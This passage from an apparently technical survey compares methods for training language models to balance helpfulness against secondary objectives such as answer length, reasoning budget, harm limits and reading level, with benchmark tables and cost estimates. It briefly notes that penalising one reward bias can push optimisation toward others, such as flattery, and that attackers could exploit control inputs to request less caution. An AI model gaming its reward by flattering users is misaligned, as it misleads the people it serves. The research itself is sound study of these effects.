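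$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

Later papers call this method R-DPO. Yuan and colleagues say they had to reverse the sign of the published term. The derivation gives a plus sign, so they may have used an earlier version of the formula.

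Suppose the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer and α is 0.01. Before training, the two log ratios are zero, so the length term alone gives a margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the preferred answer. The gradient weight is then σ(−2), or about 0.12, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. If the preferred answer were 200 tokens shorter, the weight would be 0.88, about seven times as large.

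With the same numbers, an α of 0.01 subtracts one point of reward for every 100 tokens. If 73% of people prefer an answer that is 200 tokens longer, its reward is 1 point higher than the shorter answer's before the penalty and 1 point lower after it, so training on enough such labels moves the model towards the shorter answer.

In the dialogue experiment, this penalty brought lengths close to those of the supervised model. GPT-4 rated the penalised models slightly higher on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. The training curves show that plain DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data and reached its best win rate there, while the penalised run kept improving for two passes. The penalised run finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40%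 of the KL divergence, so most of the added length here was padding. The evidence comes from one small model, with 256 sampled answers per setting.

A penalty can also overshoot. In the MultiPref experiment, R-DPO removed 77 to 89% of the extra tokens, but the model then favoured the shorter answer in the test pairs. *BA-DPO* couldn't determine whether its method preserved quality at 8 billion parameters, because the judge ranked the methods by answer length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood instead of adding a penalty, and reports answers 10 to 40% shorter with better performance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias alone redirects optimisation pressure towards others, so a developer who penalises length should also watch for changes in other traits, such as formatting or flattery.

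### Length as an instruction

No value of α corresponds to a limit such as "at most 150 words", and the right length often depends on the user. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for information about a tennis player, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. They add the desired length to the prompt as a control input.

Their method, LIFT, makes two new training pairs from each old one. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 words and the rejected one 100. The first new prompt sets a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, so the label stays. The second sets a random limit between 100 and 200, which only the shorter answer meets, so it becomes the winner. If the preferred answer was already the shorter one, both new pairs keep the original label. Applied to 3,200 pairs, minus those with answers of nearly equal length, this produced 5,954 new pairs. By the stated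 rule, 1,894 of them have reversed labels (the paper reports 1,083, which is the number of original pairs with a shorter winner). Ordinary DPO then trains on the old and new pairs together.

For each AlpacaEval prompt, the researchers set the limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of early 2024. They compared the tested model's answer with that shortest answer, and any answer over the limit lost automatically. The fourth column below is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

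| Model | Answers over the limit (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate within the limit (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 49.3 | 29.2 | 58 | 187 |
| Llama 2 70B base with DPO | 65.8 | 4.6 | 13 | 216 |
| with R-DPO, α = 0.1 | 45.0 | 7.7 | 14 | 178 |
| with LIFT | 7.1 | 13.6 | 15 | 151 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO | 7.1 | 25.1 | 27 | 143 |
| with LIFT | 3.1 | 25.6 | 26 | 161 |

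LIFT tripled the Llama 2 model's win rate, almost entirely because fewer answers exceeded the length limit. The quality of the answers within the limit hardly changed. On Llama 3, LIFT halved the violations while making the average answer longer, so the model had learned to use the length it was allowed. R-DPO shortened answers overall, but nearly half still exceeded their limits.

When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its value, the DPO model broke almost all of them, while the LIFT model broke fewer than 10%, although few of its training limits were that short. On prompts without a length instruction, LIFT raised the ordinary win rate from 8.6% to 9.9% for Llama 2 base but lowered it from 25.8% to 22.7% for Llama 3 Instruct. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that many models could follow instructions for moderate lengths, but most struggled with very short or very long ones. At 8,192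 words, only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently complied.

### Requesting an amount of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes using tens of thousands of tokens. Shortening this text saves time and money, but it can also make answers less accurate because the model uses the text to solve the problem.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow a request such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." They added random targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens to about 40,000 maths problems and used reinforcement learning with the reward

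$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\big|\,n - |y|\,\big|$$

where *n* is the requested length. A correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. If the request is for 500 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 scores −0.05, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

A second version, L1-Max, treats *n* as a maximum. It multiplies correctness by 0.5 + α(*n* − |*y*|), clipped to lie between 0 and 1. With α again at 0.0003, a correct answer at the maximum scores 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens under scores 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens over scores 0.2. Wrong answers score 0. The researchers chose a gradual penalty because a hard cutoff would provide no gradient for training.

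On maths, L1's average answer length was within about 3% of the requested length. Answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average, so the root-mean-square error was larger, at 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10%, with slightly lower accuracy at long lengths. On general-knowledge questions, which were not in the training data, the average length missed the request by 41%, mostly when long answers were requested, perhaps because there was little left to think about. Aggarwal and Welleck don't report how often L1-Max exceeded its maximum, so these results can't guarantee that an individual answer will stay within the limit.

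At long settings, the exact version was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets, and L1-Max matched that model. Short settings reduced accuracy much more on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school competition, the exact version solved 22.5% at full length and 12.3% at about 1,000 tokens. One published example requires the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. With 512 tokens, the model miscalculates the sum as 391,600 and answers incorrectly. With 3,600 tokens, it gets 291,600, checks the root and answers correctly. Words that signal checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in the model's long outputs as in its short ones.

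*BudgetThinker* (2025) also combines control tokens with reinforcement learning to train a model to meet a requested length. It lowers the budget in stages, then finishes with a mixture of budgets so that the model still follows the longer ones.

### Stopping or extending the reasoning

The software can also enforce a length while the model writes. S1, a method that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, cuts the reasoning off when the budget runs out. If the model stops too early, S1 inserts the word "Wait" to make it continue. No answer can break a limit enforced this way, and the method doesn't require training the model to control length.

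But cutting a model off in mid-calculation often leaves it without a usable answer. Aggarwal and Welleck applied S1 to the model L1 was trained from, and at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens its accuracy was 20 to 25 points below L1's. The comparison favours L1, whose training had included short reasoning, but it does show that a cutoff works badly as the only control. A developer who needs a guaranteed limit could train the model to follow a budget and keep the cutoff for the few answers that run over.

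*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) uses a cutoff as the training signal instead. The model must solve, for example, three problems within a shared budget of 5,120 tokens. Tokens within the budget carry no penalty, but a long solution to the first problem leaves less room for the third. According to the paper, this works substantially better than explicit length penalties, and the model's solutions stay shorter when it is given one problem at a time.

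### A token budget with a multiplier

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the multiplier loop to length. It maximises correctness while keeping the average length below a budget *B*. *Leash* (2025) uses a similar loop, with a target of 4,000 tokens in one experiment.

The obvious cost, (|*y*| − *B*)/*B*, made training collapse into extremely short, useless outputs. The learning algorithm, GRPO, probably contributed. It samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, the scores differ only by the multiplier λ times the cost, and the division cancels λ. Even a tiny λ then favours the shortest answer as strongly as a large one would. LACONIC sets the cost of any answer within the budget to zero, so two wrong answers of 400 and 800 tokens score the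 same under a budget of 1,500.

The method also caps λ at *B*/(*L*_max − *B*), where *L*_max is the longest answer that training allows. At that cap, a correct answer never scores below a wrong one that stays within the budget. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the change in the cost loses at most *B*/*L*_max of the best achievable reward. This bound is weak at the settings used, where a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000 allow a loss of up to 50 points of accuracy.

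The experiments are much more encouraging. Liu and colleagues started from the same model as L1 and tested on four maths benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy and average tokens for AIME 2024, the easier MATH benchmark, and all four together. ThinkPrune also trains a model to shorten its reasoning.

| Method | AIME | AIME tokens | MATH | MATH tokens | All four | Tokens, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
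| Starting model | 38.8 | 8,140 | 85.9 | 3,019 | 51.1 | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length term | 29.6 | 6,122 | 85.3 | 1,767 | 48.4 | 3,484 |
| L1-Max | 25.1 | 2,979 | 83.5 | 1,912 | 45.4 | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune | 35.0 | 4,598 | 84.2 | 1,802 | 49.7 | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, *B* = 2,000 | 34.8 | 3,976 | 85.6 | 1,556 | 50.3 | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, *B* = 1,000 | 28.1 | 2,665 | 83.8 | 1,049 | 47.1 | 1,643 |

On MATH, LACONIC removed almost half the tokens and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, so most of what it cut was unnecessary. On AIME, the same training lowered accuracy by 4 points. Halving the budget again lowered it by another 6.7 points on AIME, compared with 1.9 on MATH. AIME has just 30 problems a year, so small differences in its scores mean little, but the total decline from 38.8% to 28.1% is hard to dismiss as noise. The comparison with L1-Max is also slightly uneven, because L1-Max must handle every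 requested length while each LACONIC model handles only one.

LACONIC's average response length on the test problems was 23% over a budget of 2,000 tokens and 64% over a budget of 1,000, although it had settled near the budget during training. Training cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens and the test allowed 32,000, so a few very long answers could have raised the test average. The test may also have contained a larger share of hard problems, which a limit on the training average doesn't account for.

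Averaging over prompts is useful when the limit is on length, although it is a weakness when the limit is on harm. It lets the model use 3,976 tokens on an AIME problem and fewer on a MATH problem, which is what a developer with a fixed computing budget would want.

### Protecting the hard problems

Some methods build this difference in difficulty into the penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises length only as an answer approaches the maximum, and multiplies the penalty for correct answers by *s*^γ, where *s* is the share of attempts that solve the problem. With γ at 1, a correct answer to a problem solved once in four attempts gets a quarter of the penalty it would get if the model always solved the problem. Answers that hit the maximum without finishing always get the full penalty, so the model can't gain by running on.

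Other methods minimise length and make accuracy the constraint. The method in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) lowers the length budget for as long as performance stays above a threshold, so the developer doesn't have to guess a token count. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) rewards short answers to school maths problems, subject to minimum levels of correctness and valid formatting. GDPO, which lacks those constraints, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 127 tokens on average, but its models were less accurate than the constrained ones at all three sizes tested.

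A developer who cares about individual overruns can constrain their frequency directly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for agents, models that work through a task over many steps. It keeps a separate multiplier for each budget and raises it when the share of runs that exceed the budget is above a tolerance δ. With δ at 5%, a 12% overrun rate at one budget raises only that budget's multiplier. The method also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division changes the gradient of the constrained objective.

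## Choosing a method and counting its costs

Every family of methods can shorten answers, so a developer has to choose among them. Training on preferences alone takes the fewest resources, so it makes sense to check whether it is enough before trying anything else.

### When preference labels are enough

Pure preference optimisation is enough when the labels represent the secondary objective well, the objective does not conflict with preference, and nobody has to guarantee a level. A developer can check the first two conditions before training by measuring the *conflict rate*, the share of pairs in which the two objectives favour different answers. Near 0, the preferred answer is almost always better on the secondary objective too. Near 1, the two objectives oppose each other. Near 0.5, the preference labels carry almost no information about the secondary objective, as with reading level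 in the UPO experiments.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether this rate predicts the result of training. They also scored the supervised model's answers on both objectives and measured the correlation between the two scores. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models with MODPO at several weights and checked whether these scored higher than the supervised model on both objectives. Helpfulness was always the first objective.

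| Dataset | Second objective | Conflict rate (%) | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (human ratings) | Correctness | 3 | 0.98 | All |
| | Coherence | 7 | 0.91 | All |
| | Complexity | 20 | 0.10 | Two of five |
| | More verbosity | 23 | −0.16 | Only 0.9 on helpfulness |
| | Less verbosity | 77 | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings) | Instruction-following | 16 | 0.88 | None |
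| | Honesty | 18 | 0.85 | None |
| | Truthfulness | 19 | 0.81 | None |

On HelpSteer, correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness even when helpfulness had most of the weight. The study did not include plain DPO, but models weighted this way come close to it, so a developer probably needs no separate term for correctness but does need one for conciseness if they want concise answers.

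The measurements failed on UltraFeedback, where the second objective got worse at every weight despite the high correlations. The trained models gave repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When the researchers discouraged repetition during decoding, answers became 59% shorter and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text. The researchers used the same scoring model both times, so they can't say whether the new answers were better or the scoring model just gives repetitive text lower scores.

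Eight settings and one training run per model are too little evidence for a firm rule. A low conflict rate is a good reason to try preference training first and measure the result, but it does not guarantee any particular level.

### What each family costs

The table assumes standard implementations. An "answer" in the cost column means the computation for one ordinary answer.

| Method | Data needed | Models held in memory | Training runs | Cost per answer | Promise about the level | Can the level change later? |
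|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure preference optimisation | Preference pairs | 2 for DPO, 4 for RLHF | 1 | 1 answer | None | Only by retraining |
| Fixed weighting | Preference pairs and a secondary score | 2 for MODPO, 5 for RLHF | 1 per weight | 1 answer | None | By switching to a model with another weight |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Preference pairs and labels for the secondary objective | 6 | 1 | 1 answer | Usually an average near the limit | Only by retraining |
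| Constrained DPO | Stored answers with both scores | 2 | 1, or several to correct λ | 1 answer | Usually an average near the limit | Only by retraining |
| Control inputs | Answers or scorers that cover many levels | 1 for supervised fine-tuning, more for reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 answer | None, though the model tends to follow the request | With every request |
| Choosing among *n* answers | A scorer, plus sample answers to calibrate an average limit | The main model and the scorers | 0 | *n* answers | Every returned answer passes the scorer, or the average is near the limit | With every request |
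| Steering tokens with value models | Sampled answers with scores | The main model and 1 value model per objective | 1 or more per objective | 1 answer and several value estimates per token | Usually none | With every request |

Fixed weighting adds a secondary score model to the four models of RLHF, and constrained reinforcement learning adds a further network to predict the cost. If the secondary objective is reading level or length, a formula that needs almost no memory can replace the score model in either method. Developers can also save memory with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The frozen network can also serve as the reference model.

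The number of training runs often matters more than memory. In the MAESTRO experiments, Lee and colleagues spent about 9.3 GPU hours on each fixed-weight run and slightly less on their single model with control inputs. Control inputs therefore save almost no GPU time when a product needs only one trade-off, but they save a full run for each additional one. Extra runs matter more for larger models. Badrinath and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning on a model with 10 to 20 billion parameters or more, for 10,000 to 20,000 steps with small batches, takes weeks without industrial hardware.

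A developer can also train models at a few objective weights and merge them to approximate the weights in between. Tsoi and Dönmez trained six models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged the adapters of neighbouring models, and compared the results with models trained directly at the intermediate weights. The merged models differed from the direct ones by an average of 1.11 points of reward and 1.18 points of cost. Using the nearest trained model instead gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32. Merging takes little compute and is often accurate enough when the objective is a matter of taste, but an error of 1.18 points of cost could push a model that barely meets a harm limit over it.

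Methods that work during generation need little setup, but they use extra computation for every answer. Suppose a training run takes 10 GPU hours and an ordinary answer takes one GPU second. Best-of-20 uses 19 extra GPU seconds per answer, which exceeds the training run's total after about 1,900 answers. Best-of-n selection therefore suits a prototype, a product with few users or a limit that changes every week. For a busy chatbot, training uses much less computation.

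Token steering usually adds less computation, but the amount depends on the number of candidate tokens. With 40 candidates and two objectives, it needs 80 value estimates for each token it writes. Merging a separate model for each user prevents the server from processing different users' requests in the same batch, because each model has different weights.

### Tests on the same model and data

Different studies use different models, data and judges, so the most useful comparisons test several families together. *HelpSteer2* contains an early one, from 2024. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 70B with DPO, PPO and SteerLM 2.0, using the same human ratings and the reward model they had trained on them. These are the results after the second round of DPO and of SteerLM 2.0:

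| Method | MT Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Each method leads on a different benchmark, and several of the leads are small. PPO's advantage over the supervised model on AlpacaEval is well within the margin of error, and the intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. The researchers also used MT Bench to select checkpoints, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. The clearest difference is PPO's loss of 4 points on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to too few multiple-choice questions among the training prompts. None of the models had to keep a secondary objective within a limit, so the results can help in choosing a method for general quality but not for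 holding a secondary objective.

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that question. It steers the choice of tokens with one small value model per objective, combining their values with weights that the user chooses. Like controlled decoding, it first trains the value models on the reference model's answers. It then samples answers from the steered model and retrains the value models on them, often several times. This retraining helps with openings that the steered model can continue well but the reference model rarely does.

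The researchers compared MAVIS with Rewarded Soups, multi-objective decoding and separate PPO runs at six fixed weights, using Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. MAVIS had a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and multi-objective decoding, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it matched or exceeded the PPO runs. On helpfulness alone, MAVIS had a reward of 2.31, compared with 2.10 for PPO, at a similar KL divergence.

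The researchers kept adding rounds of training until MAVIS beat the baselines' average reward on the test prompts at a similar or lower KL divergence, so its lead on single objectives partly reflects when they chose to stop. A fair test would use separate prompts to choose the number of rounds. Even so, the experiment shows that small value models can raise a frozen model's reward about as much as PPO does. On one summarisation task with the larger model, this took 19.3 GPU hours, compared with just under 17 for PPO. Other objectives needed up to four rounds, so they may take more GPU hours to train.

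Carleton and colleagues also conclude that writing the weights into the prompt is a poor way to serve diverse preferences, which seems to contradict the MAESTRO results. Their evidence comes from MO-ODPO, which puts the weights in the prompt and trains with DPO on newly sampled pairs. It sometimes matched or beat MAVIS's front but responded poorly to changes in the weights.

Lee and colleagues had the same trouble with MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B, although their own method also puts the weights in the prompt. They point out that the DPO loss uses only the order of the two weighted scores. If one answer is both more helpful and more harmless than the other, it wins at every weight, so the model learns nothing from the pair about following the requested weights. Reinforcement learning on the weighted score also uses the size of the difference. The original MO-ODPO experiments used a larger model,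 trained all its parameters for longer, and produced a wide range of trade-offs. The conclusion about prompts in general is therefore too broad, because the evidence is only against one training recipe on small models.

Neither study included a constrained method, and no direct test has settled whether MAVIS or MAESTRO is better. The LARA experiments compared selection with constrained training, and Chittepu and colleagues found that best-of-20 selection came close to the trained models but did not match the best of them.

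### Comparing at the same level

A comparison at one setting can favour the wrong method. Carleton and colleagues asked a language model to compare answers that MAVIS and MO-ODPO produced with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred MO-ODPO in 64.5% of comparisons. A developer who saw only this result would choose MO-ODPO, although its front matched MAVIS's at just one point and its answers changed little with the weights. Equal weights also don't produce equal levels of helpfulness and harmlessness, so one method may have won by being more helpful and less harmless.

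It is better to compare models on the primary objective at the same level of the secondary one. The C-DPO experiment described earlier gives enough figures to try this. The C-DPO model that met the limit on average cost had a reward 1.9 points lower than plain DPO's. Its reward was 3.9 points higher than the *Safe RLHF* model's, but its average cost was also about 11 points higher. A straight line through the two C-DPO results, extended to the *Safe RLHF* model's cost, gives a reward of about 2.6, which reduces the lead to 2.2. The true lead is probably smaller, because each further reduction in cost usually lowers reward by more than the last.

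To draw a front, a developer needs to run each method at several settings. With a constrained method, the developer can vary the limits, as Agnihotri and colleagues do with MOPO. Hypervolume reduces the front to one number, but it includes regions that a product may never use. It also depends on which methods are in the comparison. Lee and colleagues measure the area from a corner just below the worst score of any method, so adding a very bad baseline increases every method's hypervolume.

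If the harm limit is fixed, only the part of the front near that limit matters. If users can set the weights, performance at the worst setting also matters. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward across settings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups, the next best method.

### What large developers have disclosed

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* paper gives an unusually detailed account of its training method. For the PPO model and the second round of DPO, Wang and colleagues combined three ratings into one score, with fixed weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. To predict preference better, they chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected answers on a benchmark for reward models. Complexity and verbosity had no weight, so nothing in the score held either of them at a particular level. Researchers at Meta have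 described a gate in CGPO that rejects answers that fail a check, but their paper doesn't establish whether Meta's released products use it.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues observed that the developers of most leading models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, gave little detail about their preference data. Meta disclosed that Llama 2 used over 1 million comparisons and that Llama 3 used 10 million examples for supervised and preference training together. Readers can't tell from such totals whether a developer used weights, gates, constraints or control inputs.

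Most published comparisons come from academic experiments on small models. Tsoi and Dönmez used models with 7 billion parameters, as did Lee and colleagues. Carleton and colleagues used models with up to 13 billion, and the largest model in the MOPO experiments had 8 billion. The 70-billion-parameter experiments with *HelpSteer2* and CGPO are exceptions.

The ranking of methods can change with model size. MO-ODPO won 64.5% of comparisons with MAVIS at 7 billion parameters but only 38% at 13 billion, though the researchers also changed its training settings. Larger models may follow written requests more reliably, which would favour control inputs. A developer with a large model should treat the published rankings as a list of methods to try and repeat the comparison on that model.

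### A public assistant with a fixed harm limit

Suppose a company runs a public assistant and has promised no more than one harmful answer in a thousand. Helpfulness labels conflict with this promise on dangerous requests, so pure preference optimisation is unsuitable. A fixed weight on safety doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers, and a control input would let users or attackers ask for less caution. The company should therefore train the limit into the model, using either a constraint on the share of harmful answers or a penalty on each one. A limit on the average cost would be less suitable because it allows safety compensation, where very safe answers offset harmful ones.

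Before training, the company can sample answers from the starting model to check that the limit is achievable and estimate λ. Choosing a very large penalty as a precaution can make answers less helpful. Pandit and colleagues compared a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed one of 30. The varying multiplier moved nearly half of the unsafe answers to adversarial prompts below the safety threshold. Every answer moved below it with the fixed multiplier, but many became much less helpful.

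In theory, their form of penalty gives the same best model for any sufficiently large multiplier. The loss of helpfulness may therefore mean that training reduced harm more than the limit required, or that meeting such a strict limit requires losing that much helpfulness. The company can tell which by trying several multipliers and comparing helpfulness at the same measured rate of harm.

A filter during generation can then catch some of the remaining failures. Suppose the trained model gives 5 harmful answers in 1,000, and the filter stops 80% of harmful answers and 1% of safe ones. One harmful answer gets through, which just meets the limit, but about 10 of the 14 answers the filter stops are safe. Without the constrained training, the model might give 200 harmful answers in 1,000, and the same filter would let 40 through. The filter should use a different scorer from the one used in training,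 or it will tend to miss the same harmful answers that the training scorer missed.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) addresses these unnecessary interventions. According to the paper, most steering methods offer no control over how often they interfere with answers that would have been safe anyway. The paper's method predicts how safe the finished answer will be and samples only tokens whose predicted safety exceeds a threshold that the developer sets. The company could raise this threshold quickly if a new kind of attack appeared, then retrain the model later.

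The final test has to cover the model and filter together. It needs about 3,000 fresh answers with no violations to support the promise at 95% confidence, a separate sample for each group of risky prompts, and a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The company should also compare the system's helpfulness with that of a model trained on preferences alone, to find out how much helpfulness users lose because of the limit.

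### A writing tool with a choice of reading levels

A writing tool might let its users choose a reading level from grade 4 to grade 10. A constraint alone would require a separate model for each level. The tool needs *controllability*, which He and colleagues define as a model's ability to vary its behaviour systematically with the user's stated preference. The natural choice is a control input that specifies the grade rather than a weight.

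Labelling the training data takes little effort, since a formula can grade every existing answer. If few answers are at grade 4, the developer should first add some by asking a strong model to rewrite harder ones. Supervised fine-tuning can then teach the model what each grade looks like. After fine-tuning alone, the grade of the model's answers often changes too little when the requested grade changes, so a second stage of preference or reinforcement learning should penalise the gap between the requested grade and the grade of the model's own answer.

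With only four levels, the developer could instead train a separate adapter for each. If each adapter needed as many GPU hours as a fixed-weight run in the MAESTRO study, all four would take about 37 GPU hours, compared with 9 for a single model with control inputs. Separate adapters might still be worthwhile if the single model confused neighbouring levels.

The software can also check each answer and generate another if the first is more than one grade away from the one requested. If 70% of answers are close enough after training, this takes an average of 1.4 answers per request, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 97% of the time if each has the same chance. If the untrained model succeeds only 10% of the time, it takes an average of 10 answers. A developer building on another company's model may have no access to its weights or token probabilities, but can still write the grade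 into an ordinary prompt and use the same check, at a higher cost per answer.

The developer should test every level separately, recording how often answers fall within one grade of the target and how people rate their usefulness. Readers at the intended level should also read the texts, because the formula can't detect a muddled explanation. If the grade 4 answers are accurate but leave out too much, the developer can add fuller examples at that grade and train again.
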